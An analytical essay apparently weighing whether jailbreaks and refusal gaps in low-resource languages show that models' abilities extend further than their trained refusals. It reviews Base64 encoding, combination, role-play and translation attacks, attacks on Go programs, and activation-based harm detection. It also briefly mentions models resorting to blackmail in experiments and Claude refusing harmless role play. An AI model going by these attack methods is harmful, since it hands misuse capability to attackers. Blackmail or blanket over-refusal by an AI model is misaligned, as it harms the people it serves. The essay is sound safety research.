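An observation supports a claim to the extent that it was more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this: the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds someone gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterward:

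new odds = old odds × P(gaps if the claim is true) ÷ P(gaps if the claim is false)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a reader gives the broader claim a probability of 0.5. If it is true, she expects coverage gaps with probability 0.95. If it is false, she still expects them with probability 0.7, because refusal training is new and attackers are persistent. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.36, so learning that gaps exist should move her from even odds to 1.36 to 1, a probability of about 0.58.

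Another reader agrees with the first about everything except how likely gaps would be if the broader claim were false, which he puts at only 0.2. His ratio is therefore 4.75, and he should end up about 83 percent confident in the broader claim.

There are good reasons to set that second probability high. *How I Aligned Your Model* showed how hard it is to collect refusal data even for a few dozen languages, and this would be just as hard if alignment generalized well in principle. Refusal also has to withstand people who are trying to defeat it. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter* argues that jailbreaks are techniques for misuse, not examples of misalignment. It points out that people don't require kitchenware to never do what its maker dislikes, even when the user wants it, and that people don't meet this standard themselves. A jailbreak is still a failure if alignment is defined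 as a match with the developers' intentions, but the comparison is a reason to expect such failures from systems that are otherwise well aligned.

Some jailbreaks may be unavoidable. One commenter on Andréoletti's essay cited a theorem by Yotam Wolf and colleagues as proof that a suitable prompt can make a model do almost anything it has some chance of doing, but retracted the strongest part of this claim after rereading the paper. Another replied that the existence of such prompts matters less than how hard they are to find. Cryptography similarly works because guessing the correct password takes too long, even though one exists. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible. If a jailbreak exists for every model, however well aligned, then learning that one exists for a particular model has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way. The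 useful evidence is how much effort the jailbreak took and how ordinary the input was. A jailbreak that uses a plain request in Yoruba is better evidence about generalization than one that uses a string of nonsense a program needed thousands of attempts to find.

Andréoletti's first four premises are reasons to choose a low number. If the rule is simple, the signal clear, the model informed and the developer motivated, then persistent failures should surprise anyone who expects alignment by default. But the broader claim could be false in other ways. Someone might think that alignment generalizes about as well as capabilities when developers train for it thoroughly, but still expect many gaps because refusal training so far has been thin.

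Suppose, again only for illustration, that the first reader divides the chance that the broader claim is false equally between these two views. She gives gaps a probability of 0.2 under alignment by default and 0.9 under the thin-training view. Her probability of gaps if the broader claim is false is then the average, 0.55, and finding gaps raises her confidence in the broader claim from 50 percent to about 63 percent. The same gaps lower the odds of alignment by default relative to the thin-training view by a factor of 4.5. Jailbreaks can therefore be strong evidence against alignment by default, the essay's target, but only modest evidence for the broader claim.

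### Do good answers count as much as failed refusals?

In a 2022 post, Soares called correct answers to moral questions "not much evidence either way" about the difficulty of alignment. He said he was naming them in advance so that he could point back to the post when people later presented them as good news. His view is reasonable. A capable model can work out which answer people approve of even if it doesn't care about the reasons, so correct answers are about equally likely whether or not it cares.

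Even if good moral answers count for little, failed refusals can count for a lot when the conclusion is about what present training has taught. A pupil who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 may have understood multiplication or memorized a table, but if the pupil then cannot attempt 17 × 8, they probably memorized it. Similarly, a model will refuse familiar requests whether it learned the rule or only narrow habits, but a model that learned the rule should also refuse unfamiliar requests that it understands.

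Failed refusals are weak evidence for the strongest conclusion for much the same reason that correct moral answers are weak evidence against it. In Soares's OpenMind story, training appears to work until the leap, and Soares expected AI systems to improve on measures of alignment before then while the underlying difficulty remained. His theory therefore does not predict jailbreaks in today's models, and flawless refusals would have fit it about as well. Anyone who dismisses good behavior for this reason should be equally cautious about treating bad behavior as confirmation.

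MIRI, where Soares works, does use jailbreaks as confirmation. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* lists them among "clear early indicators" that the technology is hard to control, and argues that a model's friendly manner is no sign of underlying friendliness. Counting jailbreaks as evidence but not friendliness is defensible as a claim about current training, and the memo has other evidence, such as models that resorted to blackmail in experiments. But its claim that people can jailbreak every AI to date "with just a few words" is overstated. Davies described a model that took his team of professional attackers more than seven hours to jailbreak.

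If finding gaps raises the probability of the broader claim, finding none must lower it. The first reader expected gaps with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. Her probability for the claim would rise only from 50 to 58 percent if she found gaps, but it would fall to about 14 percent if she found none, because she gave that outcome a probability of only 0.05 if the claim is true. The more confidently someone expects gaps if the claim is true, the more a model without them should count against the claim.

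Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with Andréoletti's concession that solving jailbreaks would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because a model can lack gaps for different reasons. If the first chatbots had refused harmful requests in every language after training in English alone, that would have been strong evidence for the optimists. Such refusals are much weaker evidence after developers have spent years collecting examples of each failure, since extensive patching could produce them whether or not alignment generalizes well.

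### Why hundreds of jailbreaks may be one observation

FAR.AI counted 448 distinct universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would be a mistake to treat each one as new evidence for the broader claim. If the first reader applied the ratio of 1.36 once per jailbreak, ten jailbreaks would give odds of about 21 to 1, or a 95 percent probability, and 448 would give practical certainty.

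Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the observations are independent given whether the claim is true or false, and these are not. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* attributes them to recombinations of the same 60 or so known techniques. Once a tester knows that a few of these techniques work on Grok, they should expect many combinations to work too, whether or not the broader claim is true. Each further success therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The number of successes helps judge how exposed a product is to attackers, but it adds little evidence about why the product is exposed.

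The same reasoning applies to languages. If a developer collected refusal examples mostly in English, that single decision could explain failures in Zulu, Khmer and Yoruba, so the third failure adds little evidence to the first. Andréoletti lists about eight types of technique, including translation, encodings, a change of tense and gradual escalation over a long conversation. Two causes that Wei and colleagues described, mismatched generalization and competing objectives, could explain why all of them work.

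Failures in different companies' models are not fully independent either. Developers use similar training methods and much of the same web text. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* found that attacks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. Public reports are also biased, because people post successful jailbreaks online but usually not failed attempts. FAR.AI corrects for this by running a fixed number of attacks on every model and publishing all the results, including success rates of zero.

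A new failure is stronger evidence when it rules out an existing explanation for earlier ones. Suppose a model was trained on refusals in several hundred languages, then tested in a language it handles well but that was missing from the refusal data. If it still answered harmful requests, too few training languages would be a much less convincing explanation. If it refused, the earlier failures in dozens of languages would look like the result of one fixable omission.

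## How far does refusal extend beyond its training, compared with ability?

Coverage gaps show that refusal can fail on inputs the model can still handle. Testing the broader claim, that ability extends further than refusal when inputs change, requires measuring both under the same change. The 2023 experiments that introduced mismatched generalization produced the first systematic measurements, and refusal held up better in them than the headline results suggest.

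### The experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested three chatbots that were new that spring: GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude v1.3 from Anthropic. They began with 32 harmful requests, half taken from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's collection of attacks on its models. The companies had used examples like these to guide their safety training, so the models should have been well prepared for them.

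The researchers tried up to 30 versions of each request on each model. One version left the request unchanged, and the others disguised it, surrounded it with instructions or set it inside a role play. To check the models' ability, the researchers altered a single harmless question in the same ways. Many responses were encoded or garbled, so the researchers had to label all 2,970 by hand.

They also had GPT-4 write a second set of harmful requests and kept the 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. They didn't look at this set until they had finished collecting data, which guarded against attacks that happened to suit the first 32 requests. Labeling by hand is slow, so they tried only the three most successful attacks on this set.

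When asked plainly, GPT-4 refused 94 percent of the 32 requests and Claude refused all of them. The best single attack got harmful answers to 94 percent of them from GPT-4 and 84 percent from Claude. On the larger set, the best rates were 93 percent for GPT-4 and 89 percent for Claude. An attacker who could try every method on each request and keep whichever worked would get harmful answers to all 32 from all three models.

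These rates greatly overstate coverage gaps, because the strongest attacks combined several techniques, some of which work through competing objectives. On GPT-4, encoding the request succeeded 34 percent of the time, constraining how the answer starts succeeded 22 percent of the time, and ruling out the usual forms of refusal succeeded 25 percent of the time. Combining all three succeeded 56 percent of the time, and adding demands about style and format raised this to 94 percent.

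The content of these instructions mattered, as well as their strangeness. Wei and colleagues repeated the test with the rules against refusing reversed, so that they invited apologies and warnings. The prompt looked just as odd, but GPT-4 answered no harmful requests. If unfamiliar input were enough to switch off refusal, the reversed rules should have worked too.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) instead hypothesizes that a model may resist several techniques one at a time but fail against all of them together, because its safety training covered nothing like the combination. The 2023 figures allow a rough check. If the three techniques had worked independently on GPT-4, at least one would have succeeded on about 61 percent of requests, slightly more than the combination's 56 percent, so the GPT-4 results show no sign of an extra weakness to combinations.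 The Claude results show some sign of one, since the same calculation predicts 48 percent and the combination reached 66. That difference amounts to about six of the 32 requests.

Refusal can also extend too far, as Claude's response to role play shows. Wei and colleagues took four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. Claude refused every harmful request under three of them and 91 percent under the fourth, whereas one of the same prompts succeeded on 75 percent of requests to GPT-4. The researchers found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play. But under two of the prompts, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question, so the training had spread to role plays in general, including innocent ones. A model can therefore refuse every harmful request in a new kind of input because it declines that kind of input altogether, without judging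 whether the request is harmful.

### What happened to encoded requests?

The paper's cleanest test of coverage uses Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Programmers use it often, so it is common in web text. Wei and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to read Base64 in pretraining but had never been trained to refuse requests written in it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow Base64. Under the full attack, which encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer, 91 percent of its responses were unclear. GPT-4 could follow it, and it refused less often than it did in English. A convenient way to express this change is the relative refusal loss, the share of a model's normal refusals that disappears when the input form changes:

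relative refusal loss = 1 − (refusal rate on the changed input ÷ refusal rate on the plain input)

GPT-4 refused 94 percent of plain requests, 88 percent when only the request was in Base64 and 66 percent under the full attack. Its losses were therefore 1 − 0.88/0.94, or about 6 percent, and 1 − 0.66/0.94, or about 30 percent. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Refused, plain | Refused, encoded request | Refused, full attack | Loss, encoded request | Loss, full attack |
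|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 88% | 66% | 6% | 30% |
| Claude v1.3 | 100% | 97% | 56% | 3% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 53% | 6% | 45% | 94% |

Most of GPT-4's refusals held even under the full attack. If its safety training really contained no Base64, refusal generalized to text that looks nothing like English, which is fairly impressive. People who cite the paper as proof that safety training is shallow tend to leave this out.

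The sample is only 32 requests, though. GPT-4's refusals fell from 30 to 28 when only the request was encoded, which could easily be chance. They fell to 21 under the full attack, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that refusal rate runs from about 48 to 80 percent. The larger set of 317 requests doesn't help, because it was tested only with two combination attacks and a role play.

The gap between the two losses probably has to do with how GPT-4 handled encoded text. In one of the paper's sample responses, GPT-4 first writes out a decoded request about money laundering in English and then declines it. Once decoded, the request is an ordinary harmful one of the kind GPT-4's training covered. Asking for an encoded answer makes this decoding step less likely. That demand had no effect on its own, since GPT-4 still refused 94 percent of plain English requests when told to answer in Base64.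 Refusals fell sharply only when both the request and the answer were encoded.

So the 88 percent may overstate how far refusal extended. GPT-4 may have learned to refuse in English and translated the Base64 into English before deciding. The refusals would look the same either way, and people do something similar when they read a language they know poorly. But a model that relies on translation will be more vulnerable to jailbreaks wherever it can't or doesn't translate.

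GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal loss of 94 percent is the largest in the table, but the model gave harmful answers to only 3 percent of requests under the full attack. It stopped refusing because it no longer understood the requests. Refusal loss alone would therefore rank it as having the worst coverage gap in Base64, when it has no gap there.

The harmless question was supposed to catch such cases, and it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a single question is a rough test. Claude failed it under the full Base64 attack, although it answered 38 percent of the harmful requests in the same form. GPT-4 passed it in a simple letter-substitution cipher, although 62 percent of its responses to harmful requests in that cipher were unclear. In one unclear response from the paper, a model misread a question about unlicensed guns and recommended websites for fonts.

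Wei and colleagues compared OpenAI's two models and concluded that some vulnerabilities appear only when a model becomes capable enough. That is right for Base64, but the role play worked less often on the more capable model, succeeding on 97 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 percent to GPT-4. GPT-4 could read more kinds of input, which gave it more ways to fail, but it refused more often on several inputs that both models could read.

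### The same measure in four West African languages

People rarely make requests in Base64, so a loss there is weak evidence about ordinary users. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) applied the same formula to languages that tens of millions of people speak. He named the measure Refusal Centroid Drift, after a hypothesis that models represent refusal around a central point in their internal activations and that some languages lie far from it. The measure uses only refusal rates, so it doesn't test that hypothesis.

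Faruna wrote 14 harmful requests each in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, and paired them with English requests that had the same aim. In January 2026 he put them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. It refused about 90 percent of the English requests, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. By the formula, the losses are about 39, 44, 56 and 61 percent. (The benchmark's own results list 0.35 to 0.55, which are the plain differences between the English rate and the others.)

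Only the overall drop in refusal from English is large enough to take seriously. One request out of 14 is seven percentage points, which is more than the difference between Yoruba and Igbo. The order of the languages does fit the idea that refusal weakens where training data is scarce. Yoruba has the most text online of the four, and Igala, with about two million speakers, has very little.

Even that drop involves two changes, one in language and one in framing. The English requests were blunt, while many of those in the other languages were placed in a setting such as a royal court, a folk tale or a historical record. Faruna did this because he wanted requests that a native speaker might write, and he judged that language mattered more than framing. But a model that answers a framed question in Hausa and declines a blunt one in English could still be reacting to the framing. Using the same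 framings in English for the main comparison would have separated the two effects.

The grading probably also makes the losses look larger than they are. A program searched each response for English phrases such as "I can't", so a refusal written in Yoruba could count as an answer. The program also counted very short responses as refusals, which makes the losses look smaller. Faruna lists both problems and suggests training a grader on responses that people have labeled in each language.

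There is no matching score for ability, which is the more serious omission for this question. Native wording makes the requests natural, but it doesn't show that Gemini understood them. It understood at least some, since four documented answers, one in each language, were clearly on topic. Igala appears in no major benchmark of language ability, so it doesn't have a general score either.

Aziz and colleagues did better on this point, because their comparison of high- and low-resource languages included harmless requests. By the same formula, the three models they tested lost about 50 percent of their refusals in the low-resource languages. But the study checked only whether the models tried to answer the harmless requests, and a fair comparison needs to score the answers.

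### How good are the answers?

Harmful answers are hard to score. Judging whether instructions for making a weapon would work takes an expert, who would also need to know how well the model could have done without refusal training. Wei and colleagues had only an impression that jailbroken answers were often accurate.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbreaking the models and checking their answers. In some tests, they told or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to decline biology or mathematics questions. In another, they reworded school arithmetic problems to seem to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which was enough to make Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse 92.8 percent of them.

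Their measure has the same form as the relative refusal loss. They took a model's accuracy without the added refusals, subtracted its accuracy when jailbroken, and divided the difference by the first figure. They included only responses in which the model answered, so a failed jailbreak didn't count as a loss of ability.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Showing a model many examples of answered questions reduced its accuracy by almost nothing. Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 91 percent of its accuracy on school mathematics under an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. When the attack translated requests into other languages, the same model lost more than 40 percent of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems. How well an attack defeated refusal did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

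One example is a problem about workers paid in kilograms of cargo. In the harmless version, the cargo was magical goods, and the model correctly found a difference of 20 kilograms between two workers. When the cargo was contraband, the model refused. After a jailbreak, it gave a full, confident solution with the wrong answer, 7. Anyone who counted only non-refusals would record this as a complete success for the attacker.

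Not all of these losses reflect a failure of the model's abilities. When a second model rewrites a question, it may drop a number or make the question unclear, so that even a perfect mathematician would get it wrong. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

A year later, Anthropic researchers repeated the test with stronger models and got a different result. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to five Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, with no limit on its reasoning, lost 7.7 percent.

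Much of the difference came from the models' ability to decode the input. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and in a sample of transcripts, successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers. Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the more capable models' performance. This confirms half of a 2023 prediction by Wei and colleagues, that better models would understand more and more kinds of disguised input.

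The two studies disagree about whether more capable models lose less. Nikolić and colleagues found losses about as high in the 405-billion-parameter Llama as in the smaller ones. The attacks may explain the disagreement, because a better model can decode a harder cipher, but no model can recover information that a rewritten question no longer contains. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would, which favors models that can use detailed instructions.

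The 2026 study may make ability look sturdier than it is. In the tests that let a model reason first and answer in a second step, the answer options were in plain text even when the question was in cipher. A model that doesn't understand a four-option question can also guess, and would be right about 25 percent of the time, whereas refusal rates can fall to zero. On one set of four-option questions, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 82.2 to 55.1 percent, a relative loss of 33 percent, but it lost 47 percent of its accuracy above chance.

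Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on harder tasks. Models lost more accuracy on questions that needed long reasoning than on questions that needed only recall, and even Opus 4.6 at full effort dropped from 97.0 to 73.2 percent on a set about cloning DNA. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent, searching the web and delegating subtasks to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks cut its scores by 40 percent on average, compared with 8 to 15 percent for the ordinary model on the multiple-choice questions.

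The agent in this test behaved much like GPT-4 did in 2023. By default, it decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain English. To keep it working in a cipher, the researchers had to give it examples and explicit orders, and it still went back to English in a quarter to three quarters of its turns. They also cite Guo and colleagues, who found earlier that models can translate a cipher accurately but reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in it.

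Reasoning and refusal may therefore both depend on the model turning an unfamiliar form into a familiar one. Both mostly survive when it can do this, and get worse when it has to stay in the unfamiliar form. GPT-4's loss of 30 percent under the full Base64 attack would then be less specific to safety training than it first appears, although no one scored GPT-4's reasoning under that attack.

### Why is an attacker's search a different test?

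Wei and colleagues' success rate of 100 percent came from letting the attacker choose among 28 attacks after seeing which one worked. This kind of search changes what a failure means. Suppose that a model refuses 95 percent of the variants of a harmful request, and that each variant is an independent draw. The chance that at least one of k variants gets an answer is:

1 − 0.95^k

If a model refuses a harmful request 19 times out of 20, and each try is independent, somebody with 50 tries has about a 92 percent chance of getting it to comply at least once. The model will look almost defenseless against that person. The same arithmetic applies to ability. If a model solves a type of problem in 95 percent of wordings, a person who tries 50 wordings will probably find one that it gets wrong, but people wouldn't usually conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

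Attackers search persistently for inputs that make refusal fail, but people rarely search that way for inputs that make ability fail, so ability gets an easier test. Comparing refusal under attack with ability on ordinary inputs would therefore show a gap even if the two generalized equally well. When researchers searched as persistently for failures of ability in Go, they found strategies that beat superhuman programs.

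KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacking program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. After training, it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

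The attacker beat KataGo by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by being a better Go player. It usually did this by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo's skill extended to millions of ordinary positions but not to a kind of position that an amateur can learn to handle.

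KataGo's developer then tried to repair the weakness, and so did researchers at FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the jailbreak leaderboard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Go seemed like a good place to succeed because the program is already superhuman, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a player can become more robust without giving anything up, whereas a chatbot that refuses more may become less useful.

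The first defense added positions from the ring attack to KataGo's practice games. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further against the new version, it won 92 percent of games, using 8 percent of the computing power that had gone into the defense. They also found a different trick, which gets KataGo to pointlessly give away two stones. An attacker using this trick won 91 percent of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search per move, but fewer when KataGo searched more deeply.

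The second defense alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. By the end, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time. It still lost 81 percent of games to a newly trained attacker at the moderate search setting, and training that attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defended program. The third defense used a different type of neural network, in case the old design was at fault. The new program played at professional strength but had the same weakness.

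Tseng and colleagues describe the successful attacks as mostly variations on one idea, different enough to fool the program but barely distinguishable to a person. KataGo had learned to counter particular versions of the ring attack but not the attack in general. People say much the same about refusal training, but KataGo failed at playing Go, the skill its developers trained it for with a very clear objective. Vulnerability to attacks found by search is therefore evidently not specific to alignment.

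The parallel has limits. KataGo is a specialized program that learned mainly by playing against itself, which Tseng and colleagues suspect caused the weakness. Language models learn from much more varied data, which might make their abilities harder to break. Some defenses also made KataGo harder to attack, especially when it searched deeply before each move, so abilities can be more or less vulnerable to an attacker's search, just as refusal can.

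A more serious objection to the comparison is that an attacker who beats KataGo gets an incompetent move, while a successful jailbreak gets a competent answer from a model that has only stopped refusing. The jailbroken model keeps its ability but loses its alignment, which seems to support the broader claim. But people who write jailbreaks select for this outcome. They discard inputs that produce nonsense, so the attacks they keep are the ones that leave ability intact.

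In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a program searched for strings of text that would stop Anthropic's separate filters from recognizing a harmful exchange. The best strings evaded the filters 92 to 100 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 at full effort lost only about 2 percent of its accuracy. The program selected strings for fooling the filters, not for confusing the model, and the question itself stayed in plain text. It targeted the filters rather than the model's own refusals, but in both cases the results depend on what the search selects for. A search with the opposite aim would look for inputs on which a model still declines harmful requests but fails at harmless tasks. Claude's refusal to answer a question about a unicorn suggests that such inputs exist.

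### What remains of the gap?

Leaving out attackers' searches removes the highest figures, including the success rates above 90 percent. The remaining results come from changes fixed in advance and applied to every request, such as an encoding or a translation. These changes reduce refusals by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. GPT-4 lost about 6 percent of its refusals for requests in Base64, while the models tested by Aziz and colleagues lost about half in low-resource languages. Qwen3.5 27B showed practically no gap in translation in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues.

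There is even less evidence if we also require a score for ability on the same inputs. For Base64, the best measurements of refusal come from 2023 models and the best measurements of ability from 2026 models. Zhu and colleagues found that Base64 barely affects accuracy, but they deliberately measured accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak defeated a model's safeguards, so their finding can't be compared with a refusal rate for the same models.

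Translation probably reduces ability too much to ignore. Nikolić and colleagues found a drop of more than 40 percent on competition mathematics, close to the 50 percent loss of refusals that Aziz and colleagues found. These similar figures don't show that lost ability explains most of the lost refusals, because the models and tasks differ. Competition mathematics is hard in any language, while recognizing that a request for a bomb is harmful is easy. The same models might do almost as well on easy questions after translation, in which case most of the drop in refusals would reflect a real gap between how far refusal and ability extend.

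The test with arithmetic problems about bombs and drugs comes closest to a direct comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 percent of them before any attack. Two rewriting attacks got it to answer more than 99 percent, while its accuracy fell by at most 26 percent. Refusal almost disappeared, but most of the ability remained. However, both attacks kept rewriting each question until the model answered, so they searched specifically for wordings it wouldn't refuse. Developers also have no reason to object when a model does arithmetic about imaginary bombs.

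Refusal therefore extends less far beyond its training than ability does. The evidence is most convincing in low-resource languages, where models attempt harmful requests that they would decline in English, even when nobody has searched for a weak spot. The size of the gap is uncertain because refusal rates and accuracy scores aren't on the same scale. A fairer comparison would use an ability about as simple as refusing, such as telling whether a sentence in Swahili describes violence, and test both on the same models with the same sentences.

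A second comparison would help show whether the gap has anything to do with safety. Developers could train a model in English on a harmless habit, using as many examples as they use for refusals, and measure how much of it survives in Swahili. Nikolić and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they used about 8,800 examples to train Llama models to decline mathematics questions and later attacked them with translated questions, but they were studying the accuracy of the answers. If a harmless habit weakened as much as refusal does, the likely cause would be narrow training in one language. If it carried over much better, the weakness would be specific to refusal.

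## Does the model fail to recognize harm, or fail to act on it?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili may not have detected that the Swahili request was harmful, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by counting refusals.

The difference matters because recognizing harm is itself a capability. If a model fails to recognize a harmful request in Swahili, this capability and the trained refusal have failed together, and the case shows only a limit of understanding. If the model recognizes the harm and still doesn't refuse, its capabilities have generalized further than its alignment (in the behavioral sense), as the broader claim predicts. Andréoletti's argument also needs this second reading, since one of his premises is that the model recognizes a request as harmful even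 while answering it.

### How to measure harmfulness inside a model

Researchers can look for the difference in the internal calculations of open models. Each layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, each list has 3,584 entries. Harmful requests tend to produce different activations from harmless ones, and averaging over many requests makes the difference clearer.

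Aziz and colleagues, who found the large drop in refusals in low-resource languages, averaged the activations of harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless requests. Dividing the result by its length gives the harmfulness direction, v:

v = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of that difference

A new request gets a harmfulness score, s, by projection, which measures how far its activation h lies along this direction:

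s = h · v

Suppose activations had only two entries, and harmful requests averaged (4, 5) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A request with the activation (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while one with the activation (2, 1) scores 2, so the first looks more harmful.

Researchers usually measure how well such scores sort requests with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 1 for perfect sorting and 0.5 for guessing.

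AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Swahili, they score about 5 and 1. The AUC is perfect in both languages, but the model refuses nothing in Swahili.

### Refusals fall, but the scores still separate

Aziz and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They computed the direction from ten high-resource languages and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. Removing the direction from the models' middle-layer activations cut refusals in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15 percent in the other two. The direction therefore affects whether these models refuse.

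Most of the drop in refusals came in the six low-resource languages. In seven medium-resource languages, such as Arabic and Hindi, the models refused 78.9 percent of harmful requests on average. In the low-resource languages, Gemma's refusal rate fell by about 26 percent in relative terms, and Qwen's fell by about 66 percent. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4 percent of harmful requests and 5.4 percent of harmless ones, so its refusals there were unrelated to whether a request was harmful.

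Yet the direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, even though it was computed without data from any of them. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including several in which the model rarely refused. But in all three models, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so they were less likely to reach the range in which the model refuses.

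If low scores are the problem, raising them should help. The researchers added the direction to Qwen's activations in increasing amounts, and refusals in the low-resource languages recovered, although they required a larger amount than refusals in English or French did. This is weak evidence by itself, because Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Adding it could therefore make a model refuse every request even if the model didn't recognize harm in any of them.

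A high AUC has a similar weakness as evidence that the model recognizes harm. It shows that a researcher can detect harmfulness from the activations, just as a doctor can detect an infection from a patient's blood before the patient knows about it. It doesn't show whether the model can use that information, though a more selective repair would help to settle this.

### How far do a few examples repair refusal?

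Aziz and colleagues next trained a small classifier, mainly on the high-resource languages, to label each request harmful or harmless based on the model's activation. A program then adds the harmfulness direction if the label is "harmful" and removes it otherwise. The model's parameters don't change.

The researchers gave the classifier 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The average refusal rate in these languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent for harmful requests, but only from about 10 to 12.7 percent for harmless ones. The switch helped Qwen and Gemma even without examples in the new language. Llama got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones only when it had those examples, and got worse without them.

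The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. Gemma failed to refuse 315 of 3,432 harmful requests, and in 94 percent of those cases the classifier had not labeled the request as harmful. Qwen failed to refuse 1,281. In 68 percent of those cases, the classifier had labeled the request as harmful and the program had added the direction, but Qwen answered anyway. Resetting a threshold would not fix these failures, which occurred on more than half of all the harmful requests put to Qwen in Amharic.

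Most of the requests were machine-translated, which can make them sound unnatural. But the switch also worked on requests that native speakers had written or edited, in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Gemma's refusals of the harmful requests in this set rose from 14.9 to 88.7 percent, and Qwen's rose from 6.0 to 68.1 percent. The classifier missed only about 5 percent of the harmful requests.

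All three models are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently. The AUC uses the benchmark's own labels, so the automated judge's errors don't affect it. The refusal rates do depend on the judge, which was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant responses as non-refusals, so some of the Khmer and Sinhala responses counted that way may have been useless to an attacker.

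Small models can fail to identify what a request is about. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that read a retrieved page before answering. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of the task 99.2 percent of the time in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4 percent across four lower-resource languages. A model might detect that a request concerns something dangerous without understanding what it asks for. The harmfulness score would still be high enough to classify the request correctly, but saying that the model knew and answered anyway would overstate what it understood.

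### Does the model recognize harm, or only alarming words?

The harmless requests used by Aziz and colleagues were everyday instructions that people might give a writing assistant. A few alarming words are enough to tell a request for help with a bombing from one of these. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a computer process. They fitted a classifier to English activations and applied it unchanged to nine other languages.

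One of their models was Qwen2.5-7B, which makes it possible to set their results beside the refusal rates from the earlier study:

| Language | Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues) | AUC against everyday requests (Balani and Panda) | AUC against harmful-sounding requests (Balani and Panda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 85.1% | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 82.5% | 1.000 | 0.961 |
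| Hindi | 66.3% | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Recognition of harm looks almost perfect in every language when harmful requests are compared with everyday ones. When they are compared with harmless requests that sound harmful, recognition falls close to chance in Amharic, so Qwen probably fails to refuse in Amharic largely because it doesn't recognize the harm. Hindi is a much better example of a failure to act, because the classifier still sorts Hindi requests well, but Qwen refuses about a quarter fewer of the harmful ones than it does in English.

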